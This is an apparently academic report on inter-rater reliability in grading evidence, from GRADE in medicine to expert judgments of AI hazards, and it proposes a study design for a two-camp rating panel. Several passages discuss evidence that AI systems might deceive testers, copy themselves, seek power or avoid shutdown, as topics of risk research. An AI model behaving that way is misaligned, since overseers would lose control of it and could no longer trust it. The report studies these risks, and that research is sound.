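New studies can also repeat the mistakes of old ones. Djulbegovic's team recalls that many observational studies suggested hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%. Doctors advised millions of women to take it, and then randomised trials suggested the opposite. If researchers had tested the earlier estimate only against more observational studies, it might well have looked stable.

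GRADE would have started that evidence at low, which would have been the right warning. It may be better at separating trials from observational studies than at separating trials from each other, but we can't tell from the update studies, because Cochrane reviews contain mostly trials. A high grade doesn't rule out error either. In *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues found that outcomes with high grades commonly carried these risks.

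### How a panel can agree more without being more accurate

Shared training can make raters agree more without making their ratings more accurate. Suppose an instructor teaches that every unblinded trial has a serious risk of bias. The students will then agree about unblinded trials, including those that counted deaths, where blinding matters much less. Without the course, they would have disagreed more, but some of them would have rated the trials that counted deaths correctly.

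Deference to a senior member can increase agreement within a panel while making the panel less accurate. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a bias is serious, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree 58% of the time, and a majority vote will be right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, agreement rises to 100% and the panel's accuracy falls to 70%.

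A panel can also increase agreement by making its categories broader. If two people drew grades at random in the proportions that Starck and Boutron found, they would match about 30% of the time. Merging "low" with "very low" would raise that to about 54%, but kappa would be zero in both cases. Merging grades can be reasonable, since the lower grades predicted stability about equally well. But guideline panels treat moderate and low evidence differently when deciding how strongly to recommend a treatment, so merging those two would remove a distinction that they use.

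Finally, raters can default to "low", which is a safe choice because it is almost never visibly wrong. If later trials overturn the estimate, the rater had already warned that it was uncertain, and if they confirm it, nobody complains. Raters who called everything low would always agree with each other and would match 37% of Cochrane's published grades, but their C index would be 0.50. Gartlehner's results suggest that real raters may somewhat favor "low" too.

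### Why agreement is still worth having

Defenders of reliability can reply that agreement is valuable even when nobody can check accuracy. It is fairer to companies, because equally good trials get the same grade whichever panel rates them. Agreement also makes ratings predictable, which helps researchers plan studies. If they know how a panel will judge unblinded assessment, they can decide whether to pay for blinding.

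Grades also need a shared meaning. Producers and users of reviews in Gartlehner's survey attached similar probabilities to each grade, so a reader will probably understand roughly what the raters meant. In *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues call GRADE a suitable way to convey uncertainty, even though they found that it predicted stability poorly. But a grade can mislead readers even when they understand it as the raters do. Readers took the bottom grade to mean that an estimate had at most a one in three chance of holding up, and more than half of the estimates with that grade held up.

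Agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are fair, because raters can consistently apply a rule that is unfair to a whole field. The nutrition researchers claimed that GRADE was unfair in this way when their cohort studies got low grades.

The best argument for reliability may be that consistent errors are easier to correct. If estimates graded "insufficient" hold up about half the time, panels can publish that figure next to the grade. Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues recommended adding numerical predictions to the definitions of the grades once the data exist. But a figure measured on one panel's grades applies to another's only if both panels mean the same thing by "insufficient".

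## How much do experts agree when they judge AI hazards?

Nobody seems to have measured how reliably people rate the certainty of evidence on AI hazards. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which several raters independently graded the same evidence, although one may exist elsewhere. No tests like those of GRADE's reliability are known for the International AI Safety Report, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, or outside reviewers of an AI developer's own risk report.

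Researchers have instead asked experts how probable an AI catastrophe is, how severe the harm from AI will be, and whether particular AI answers are safe. Experts who agree on these questions may still disagree about the quality of the evidence. For example, two experts may both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, even though one relies on experiments that the other considers worthless.

### Psychiatrists rating the safety of AI answers

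The closest thing to a GRADE reliability test comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. Working alone, they then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

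| Factor | Single-rater ICC (95% confidence interval) | ICC for the average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.12) | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.25) | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29) | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.25) | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33) | 0.51 |
| Actionability | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.35) | 0.53 |
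| Active listening | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.37) | 0.56 |

Every single-rater ICC is lower than the single-rater ICC of 0.38 that Wu's team found for GRADE. But the psychiatrists' scores for an answer were usually close. Jafari and colleagues report a mean absolute deviation that averaged between 0.46 and 0.60 points, depending on the type of risk. If they measured it from the mean of the three scores, it would be 0.44 when one rater differs by one point from the other two, and 0.67 when the scores are 3, 4 and 5. The ICCs may therefore be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, since they all came from mainstream models.

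The raters also hardly distinguished the likelihood of harm from its severity. Their scores on the two factors had a correlation of 0.91. A panel that wants separate judgments can't assume that separate scales will produce them.

#### Was disagreement worst on suicide?

Jafari and colleagues' data show that the psychiatrists disagreed most on hallucinations, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.602, although the paper reports that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The deviation was 0.598 for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. It was lowest for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.461, which is 0.137 points below suicidal thoughts (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.024 to 0.256). The psychiatrists therefore probably did disagree more about dangerous topics, but only by a small fraction of a point.

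Agreement is also low on some other topics. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians rated each answer to questions about diabetes. A chatbot wrote some of the answers and clinicians wrote the rest. The single-rater ICC was only 0.09 for clinical accuracy. For overall quality it was 0.27 (0.19 to 0.34), almost the same as the 0.27 that Jafari and colleagues calculated across all their factors. The diabetes researchers called their 0.27 "fair", while Jafari and colleagues, using Cicchetti's scale, called theirs "poor".

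#### One strict rater

Much of the disagreement about boundaries came from one psychiatrist, Rater C, who gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A's scores averaged 3.8. In interviews, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

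This pattern also explains why Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative, at −0.20. Alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the scores, and a difference in strictness is enough to make it negative. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, they would disagree every time, whereas two scores drawn from the shuffled pile would differ only half the time. Alpha would be about 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, although neither rater had ranked any answer above another. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as some raters scoring low when others scored high, but the ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so there is no sign that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders.

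Jafari and colleagues argue that the raters held incompatible but reasonable clinical philosophies, and that developers who train AI systems on expert ratings should stop averaging those ratings. They are right that the average of A's and C's scores, about 3, would represent neither rater's standard. But much of the gap could have closed if someone had decided beforehand whether the scale required an explicit disclaimer. Like the imprecision threshold in GRADE, such a rule would make the raters answer the same question, but it wouldn't show whose standard was better.

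The evidence that C had a consistent philosophy is also ambiguous. Jafari and colleagues describe C as strict throughout, partly because C gave the highest average scores for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. But they define a 5 in two different ways. In one place it means the most harm, which supports their description. Elsewhere it is the best score on every factor, which would mean C was the least worried about harm. The second definition seems more likely to be the one C used, because under the first, C would have judged nearly every answer to be about as harmful as the scale allows.

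### How severe will the harm be?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of how experts judge AI hazards. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

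The experts considered 24 risks, including cyberattacks, job losses and false information. They rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. This restriction did not apply to a final question about their main concerns. They used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk and how responsible various groups are for dealing with it. To rate severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

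#### Agreement at the extremes

Experts agreed most about who is highly vulnerable and who bears primary responsibility. They rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) as the most responsible. When the median rating for a group's vulnerability to a risk was 5, the experts reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when the median was "moderately vulnerable".

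Part of that difference comes from the definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. If the median is 5, the highest rating, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5. The median can be 3 even when few experts choose 3. For example, if 45% choose 2, 10% choose 3 and 45% choose 4, every answer is within one point of the median, but only 10% are exactly on it, far too few for consensus.

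None of this measures inter-rater reliability, because from the second round onwards the experts could see how everyone else had voted. Their first-round answers would be a better measure. Saeri and colleagues have made the data public, so somebody could check how much the experts agreed before they saw each other's ratings.

#### Similar scores, different catastrophes

On severity, Saeri and colleagues found that median scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level, while experts differed sharply over the probability of the worst level. Both can be true because a single score hides how an expert spread the 100 points. Here are two invented experts:

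| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Expert B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |

The two have the same average, but A rules out a catastrophe and B gives it a one in five chance. The score also treats every step between levels as equal. Measured in deaths, "substantial" harm means fewer than 100, "severe" up to a million and "catastrophic" more than a million. An expert who moves 10 points from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises the average by only 0.1, though a decision-maker would consider the shift very large.

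The published averages give some idea of how much the real experts differed. Their mean probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, if current practices continue, was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). That interval reflects uncertainty about the mean, and individual answers varied much more. With 34 to 163 raters, its width implies a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 31 percentage points, so some experts were probably near zero and others at 40% or more.

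Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to a lack of precedents. Experts can use past losses to estimate the cost of cybercrime, but they have no past frequency for AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The experts disagreed more about risks of that kind.

Even experts who gave the same probability may not have meant the same thing. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or similarly grave damage to things like democracy and privacy. One expert could have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a wave of fraud. The mean probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12% in a second scenario, where governments and companies take "pragmatic" measures against the risks. Saeri and colleagues described these measures only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different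 policies.

The experts' averages may also be higher than those of AI specialists in general. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't, and each expert rated the risks they specialise in. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, and only 26.8% of the experts picked it. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

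### How probable is an existential catastrophe?

The Delphi study circulated summaries of experts' reasons. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute went further and had two opposed camps argue with each other for eight weeks, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned camp had 11 experts in relevant fields. The sceptical camp had two such experts and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects.

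Everyone estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. These are the medians:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical camp | 0.10% | 0.12% |

How much the camps converged depends on the measure. The gap between their medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9. The concerned camp's median odds were about 330 times the sceptical camp's at the start and about 210 times at the end. On the log-odds scale, which suits EFSA's probability judgments, the gap shrank by only 8%. For comparison, the odds given by the 16 experts on EFSA's BPA panel differed by a factor of about 60 from lowest to highest, even including each expert's own uncertainty.

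Persuasion may explain even less than this. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each camp could summarise the other's arguments well.

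The camps agreed much more closely on other questions. Both thought it very likely that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned at 40%. But that question also counted the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, so the closer numbers don't show agreement about extinction. The camps also had very different timescales in mind, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

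People who disagree about a probability may still agree about what to do. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### What do the camps disagree about?

Experts may disagree about AI hazards because sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

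Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, meaning the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field therefore suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research.

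But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave participants a short text about AI, their views hardly changed. Rosenberg's sceptics are stronger evidence against the explanation, because they spent weeks studying the arguments and were still sceptical afterwards.

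Only about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted for Field's survey took part, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single AI safety fellowship, so their averages are weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

The survey also shows how a vague question can produce agreement. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. A person can consistently hold both views, so the 77% figure is weak evidence of how probable respondents thought a catastrophe was.

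#### Facts, forecasts, causes and values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for exactly where opposing arguments diverge. They studied what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break each argument into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions, then compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists'. Of the 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, 7,526 had incompatible conclusions.

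The table shows what share of "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others, were of each type. The numbers in brackets show what share of all premises were of that type, which is the share we would expect if every premise were equally likely to be disputed. The exception is the 33% for values in the debate about relationships, which is a share of all disagreements, including those that are not roots. The table leaves out disputes over definitions, which make up the rest of the first two columns.

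| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

Speakers seldom disagreed about facts, although they talked about them a lot. On existential risk, for example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable and largely agreed about current technology. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he expected other AI systems to help contain dangerous ones. Yampolskiy expected systems that modify themselves and thought a single failure could be final.

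Values seemed to matter more in the debate about relationships, where some speakers doubted that a friendship with an AI can be genuine even if it makes people less lonely. That debate had few speakers, so the higher share of value disputes could be due to chance.

These results come from guests on one podcast, who may argue differently in front of an audience than they would on a panel. Language models classified the disagreements. Two people checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but that check did not cover the later classification.

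Koçak and colleagues think their findings match those of Rosenberg's project. This is mostly right, since Rosenberg's camps also had different expectations about how fast AI will advance and how society will respond. Koçak and colleagues also think disagreements over causes and forecasts can narrow as evidence arrives. That is harder to reconcile with Rosenberg's project, in which the camps disagreed about forecasts and still found little near-term evidence that would bring them together.

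### Would new evidence bring the camps closer?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

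The camps also differed in what evidence would change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Evidence that persuades one camp could therefore fail to persuade the other. Each camp also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own members change their minds, which suggests that opinions within a camp are not fully independent.

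Track records don't yet show which camp deserves more trust. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on an earlier project by the same institute, in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction in much the same way. On 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. This weakens arguments that relied on slow progress, but it doesn't test forecasts about 2100.

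The cruxes also come closest to showing how the camps judge the quality of evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics mostly distrusted these and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. In GRADE's terms, this looks like a dispute about indirectness, similar to the one between EFSA and EMA over whether a change in mouse immune cells shows harm to people. Koçak and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for cases where two speakers accept the same experiment but disagree about how much it proves. These would probably fall under causal disagreements or differences in forecasts. Some apparent disagreement about how AI will behave may therefore be disagreement about how far to trust the evidence. Nobody has yet asked the two camps to grade that evidence separately.

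## How could reliability be measured for a panel rating evidence on AI hazards?

Nobody will know how much a panel's ratings of evidence on AI hazards depend on who sits on it until both camps have graded the same evidence. A fairly ordinary reliability study could measure this. One research team has already done part of such a study, and its published scores show several problems that a larger one should avoid.

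### Three raters and 75 scores

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence that AI systems could escape human control. It is an exception to the lack of reliability tests described in the previous section. It covers eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-copying. For each of 25 pairings of a study with a property, three raters judged whether the test measured the property (construct validity), whether it covered the whole property (content validity) and whether the result would carry over to real use (external validity). The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient".

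All three raters chose the same score in 45 of 75 cases (60%). Fleiss's kappa was 0.24 but AC1 was 0.67, because 79% of all scores were "caution". The published table of individual scores shows that 43 of the 45 unanimous scores were "caution". In the other 32 cases, at least one rater chose a score other than "caution", and all three agreed in only two. So the raters mostly agreed that the studies had weaknesses, but seldom agreed on which studies were better or worse than usual.

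Uuk and colleagues settled each score by majority vote, then applied fixed rules to turn the scores into a judgment. A single "insufficient" score makes the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores make the property "highly" plausible or implausible, depending on what the study found, and fewer make it "weakly" plausible or implausible. If we apply these rules to each rater's own scores, all three raters reach the same judgment in only 9 of the 25 cases. Kappa for these judgments is 0.07 and AC1 is 0.45.

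Voting on each dimension separately can even produce a judgment that most of the raters would not have reached. One of the studies found little sign of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. These were its scores:

| | Construct | Content | External | Judgment under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
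| Rater 2 | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |
| Rater 3 | Caution | Reasonable | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Majority vote | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |

No other study in the assessment received a "highly" judgment. In two further cases, two raters' scores pointed to "speculative", but the vote produced "weakly plausible". A panel should therefore ask each rater for an overall grade as well as domain scores, and publish both.

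All three raters also list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They had access to the same AI-generated notes on each study, which Uuk and colleagues describe as a partly shared input. The coefficients therefore describe, at best, agreement among like-minded raters.

To see how much strictness matters, they also worked out what a stricter and a more generous rater might have concluded. The judgment on agency (a system's ability to act and plan by itself) ranged from "speculative" to "highly plausible", and the judgment on situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". These raters were hypothetical, and a full study would recruit real people who differ in strictness.

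### Choosing the claims

Suppose 20 raters, ten from each camp, rate 25 claims. Each claim should be specific enough that the raters all judge the same thing. Uuk's framework includes the claim "Near-future AI is capable of situational awareness", but raters could easily disagree about what counts as "near-future" or "capable". A better claim would name a model, a test and a threshold, for example that the model recognised it was being tested in more than half of the test conversations.

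Broad risk categories cause similar trouble. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Stating in the claim how the harm comes about would leave less room for confusion.

Long arguments need to be split into parts that are rated separately. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that an AI system is safe to release. That part has seven components, and being 95% confident in the whole would require about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ is 0.95). With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be only 48%. The concerned camp relies more on arguments with several steps, so a study that rated such an argument as one claim would show that the camps disagree but not which steps they disagree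 on.

Some of the claims should say that AI is dangerous in some respect, and others that it is safe. A worried rater might rate every claim of danger one level too high and every claim of safety one level too low. If all 25 claims were about danger, this rater would just look lenient, but with a mixture, the pattern would appear as disagreement about which claims are well supported. A few extra claims from a field in which neither worried nor unworried raters have a stake, such as medicine, would show whether one group is stricter about evidence in general. The researcher should analyse these extra claims separately, because adding very different items can inflate an ICC.

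### A fixed file of evidence

For each claim, every rater should get the same file of studies, with a closing date. Otherwise, one rater might have read a paper that another had missed, and their ratings could differ for that reason rather than because they judged the evidence differently. Two people from opposite camps should compile the files, and each may add material but not remove what the other has added. The files should include theoretical arguments where one camp considers them relevant, since leaving them out would decide part of the dispute in advance.

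Raters will still bring outside knowledge. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) proposes a procedure in which assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each risk estimate. Raters here could do the same and mark anything that did not come from the file. This adds work, but it lets the researcher check whether a surprising grade came from the evidence or from something the rater already believed.

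### Certainty and probability

Each rater judges how well the evidence in the file supports each claim and, separately, how likely the claim is to be true given everything the rater knows. A rater might think the only experiment on a claim is poor but still consider the claim 90% likely because it follows from something well established.

Barrett and colleagues make a similar distinction with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose predictions are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster's method, while the prediction itself is about tomorrow's weather. Uuk and colleagues warn readers about the same confusion. They use "weakly plausible" to mean that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, but a reader could easily think it means the risk is unlikely.

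Experts disagree about how likely AI hazards are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the probability of loss of control "particularly contested", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes from the lack of consensus that researchers need better methods for assessing the risk. A study that asks experts separately about the probability and the evidence can show whether they also disagree about the evidence, or assess it similarly and differ only in their prior beliefs.

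People may not keep the certainty of the evidence apart from the probability of harm. The psychiatrists in the previous section gave almost interchangeable scores for the likelihood and the severity of harm. Collecting all the certainty grades first and asking about probability in a later session would help, and the researcher should publish the correlation between the two.

### Recruiting from both camps

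Before the volunteers see any claims, the researcher sorts them into camps with a short survey. The researcher could ask for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and class people who answer above 10% as concerned and people who answer below 1% as sceptical. The camps' medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's project were well beyond these cut-offs. Those in between could form a third group if there are enough of them. The researcher has to fix the cut-offs in advance, because sorting raters by their ratings would produce two camps even if the ratings were random.

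The two camps should also have similar backgrounds. In that project, most of the sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned participants were subject experts, so any difference between the camps could partly have been due to their professions.

Every rater would rate every claim, in a different random order for each rater. If raters chose their own claims, the strict ones might happen to choose those with the weakest evidence, and nobody could tell whether their low ratings came from strictness or weak evidence. Randomizing the order keeps fatigue from always affecting the same claims.

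Barrett and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to rate safety arguments, using a version of the Delphi method in which language models take the place of experts. This also makes the result easier to reproduce. But the models can't replace the human raters here, because getting the same answer on every run doesn't show whether people from opposed camps would agree.

### Rating, discussing and rating again

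All 20 people first practise on a few spare claims, so that misunderstandings of the scale don't count as disagreement. Each person then rates the 25 claims alone. Only these first ratings of the 25 claims can measure inter-rater reliability.

The researcher then randomly splits the raters into two panels, each with five people from each camp. The panels discuss the claims with no contact between them, and then everyone rates the claims again in private. Privacy makes it easier for raters to disagree with their own camp or resist a persuasive colleague.

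With two panels, the researcher can tell whether discussion made the ratings more repeatable. If the members of a single panel moved closer together, they might have found a mistake in somebody's reasoning or followed the most confident member. Finding a mistake is the more likely explanation if two panels move towards the same ratings. If members agree more within each panel but the two panels' ratings move further apart, discussion has made the result depend more on the choice of panel.

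At half an hour per claim, the median time for GRADE with a checklist, the first round would take each rater 12.5 hours and the whole panel 250 hours. The files might well take twice as long, since many papers on AI hazards use unfamiliar methods. Even so, the typical participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent longer than that, so people can be recruited for this much work.

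### What would replace GRADE's starting levels?

GRADE starts randomised trials at high certainty because random allocation prevents confounding. Confounding is often a smaller problem in laboratory tests of AI models, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions. It is usually harder to know whether the test resembles real use. Starting levels based on randomisation could therefore put an artificial test at high and a well-documented real incident at low. There are a few randomised trials on AI hazards, but Uuk's raters still gave one of them, on how persuasive chatbots are, "caution" on all three dimensions, partly because its participants were too alike.

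A handful of published schemes start from something else.

| Scheme | What determines the rating | Difficulty for a divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| *Not Every Input Needs Everything* | The kind of claim, then GRADE's five domains | The starting level may settle the result |
| *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | Separate quality criteria for each type of evidence | No common scale across types |
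| The climate panel's confidence scale | Evidence and agreement among experts | Agreement is part of the rating |
| Uuk and colleagues | Three kinds of validity, with no starting level | Most scores fall in the middle |

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviews methods for deciding which parts of an AI system should handle each input. It starts descriptive findings at high certainty. Claims that one approach performs better than another start at low certainty because they depend on comparisons the developers chose. All of these comparative claims ended at low or very low. Those grades may well be right, but raters could agree on them without reading much of the evidence.

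*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives different criteria for different types of evidence. A benchmark comparison of two systems should be fair, cover the same ground for both and be statistically significant. A mathematical model of risk should have transparent assumptions, fit the available data and come with a test of how much the result depends on each assumption. These criteria would make good checklist items, but a rater couldn't use them to compare an excellent risk model with a mediocre benchmark.

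The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses five levels of confidence. According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), the levels reflect the quality and quantity of the evidence and how far experts agree, and statements with "very low" confidence are mostly left out of the final reports. These practices make sense for a summary of a field, but basing ratings on agreement would make a reliability study circular, because raters would have to judge how much people like themselves agree. A panel on AI hazards that left out its "very low" statements could also lose many of the claims that the camps argue about most.

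A simple alternative is to start every claim that rests on experiments at high and lower the rating mainly for indirectness. Suppose a model deceived its testers in 12% of 10,000 runs. A claim about the test could stay at high, because the evidence for it is strong. For the claim that the same model deceives its ordinary users, raters would take off one or two levels, depending on how artificial they thought the test was. The camps seem to disagree mainly about how far tests and theory apply to the real world, and this scheme would make that disagreement visible in a single domain, indirectness.

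A starting rating is harder to set for purely theoretical arguments. Under a fixed rule, such as starting them all at very low, raters would agree on the starting rating only because they had no choice. It seems better for a study of agreement to let raters choose the rating and to measure how much their choices differ.

An adapted method still counts as GRADE if the changes are small enough. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* allows other names for the domains, but it says raters should assess each important outcome separately, define the four grades as GRADE does, and present the evidence in GRADE's tables. A panel that changes the meaning of "moderate" should give its scale another name, or readers will assume its grades have the same meaning as in medicine.

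### Two camps on one panel

In this invented example, a panel split into two camps grades claims on a four-level scale from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). The claims' overall level of support has a variance of 0.50. On each claim, one camp grades above the overall level and the other equally far below it. Which camp is higher changes from claim to claim. This disagreement adds a variance of 0.25, which typically puts the camps about one level apart. Individual noise in each rater's grades adds a variance of 0.30.

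1. The total variance of a single rating is 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.05.
2. Across the whole panel, only the 0.50 is common ground, so one rater's ICC is 0.50 / 1.05 = 0.48.
3. Within a camp, everyone shares the camp's opinion about each claim, so the 0.25 counts as agreement too. The ICC is 0.75 / 1.05 = 0.71.
4. If ten raters, five from each camp, average their grades, the camps' opinions cancel out and the noise shrinks to 0.30 / 10 = 0.03. The reliability of the average is 0.50 / 0.53 = 0.94, provided that any new panel has the same balance.
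5. Now take two very large panels, one from each camp. Noise disappears, and each panel's grades have a variance of 0.75. The panels share the 0.50, but where one goes up the other goes down, which takes away 0.25. Their correlation is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33.

All these figures describe the same people, so a press release could truthfully report a reliability of 0.94 even though the two camps hardly agree on which claims have good evidence.

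The 0.94 depends heavily on balance. Suppose that one panel of ten has more members from the first camp, and a second panel has the reverse mixture. Their average grades would correlate as follows:

| Members from each camp | Correlation with a panel of the reverse mixture |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.94 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.81 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.66 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.32 |

A panel drawn entirely from one camp would not notice the problem. Its average grades would have a reliability of 0.75 / 0.78 = 0.96 when measured against other panels from the same camp, slightly higher than the balanced panel's.

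Balancing a panel between camps makes its result repeatable, but not necessarily correct. If 90% of qualified experts belonged to one camp, a balanced panel would give the other 10% half of the votes. That is sensible for measuring disagreement but questionable for settling it. If a study publishes each camp's average, readers can weight the camps differently.

#### When one camp is only stricter

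The camps could also agree on how the claims compare with each other but differ in strictness, with one camp always grading a level lower. This difference in strictness also has a variance of 0.25, so the ICC for absolute agreement is again 0.50 / 1.05 = 0.48. The ICC for consistency excludes this variance and rises to 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63.

| | Camps disagree about which claims are well supported | One camp is a level stricter |
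|---|---|---|
| One rater, whole panel: absolute agreement | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One rater, whole panel: consistency | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| One rater, within a camp | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Average of five raters from each camp | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correlation between large panels from opposite camps | 0.33 | 1.00 |

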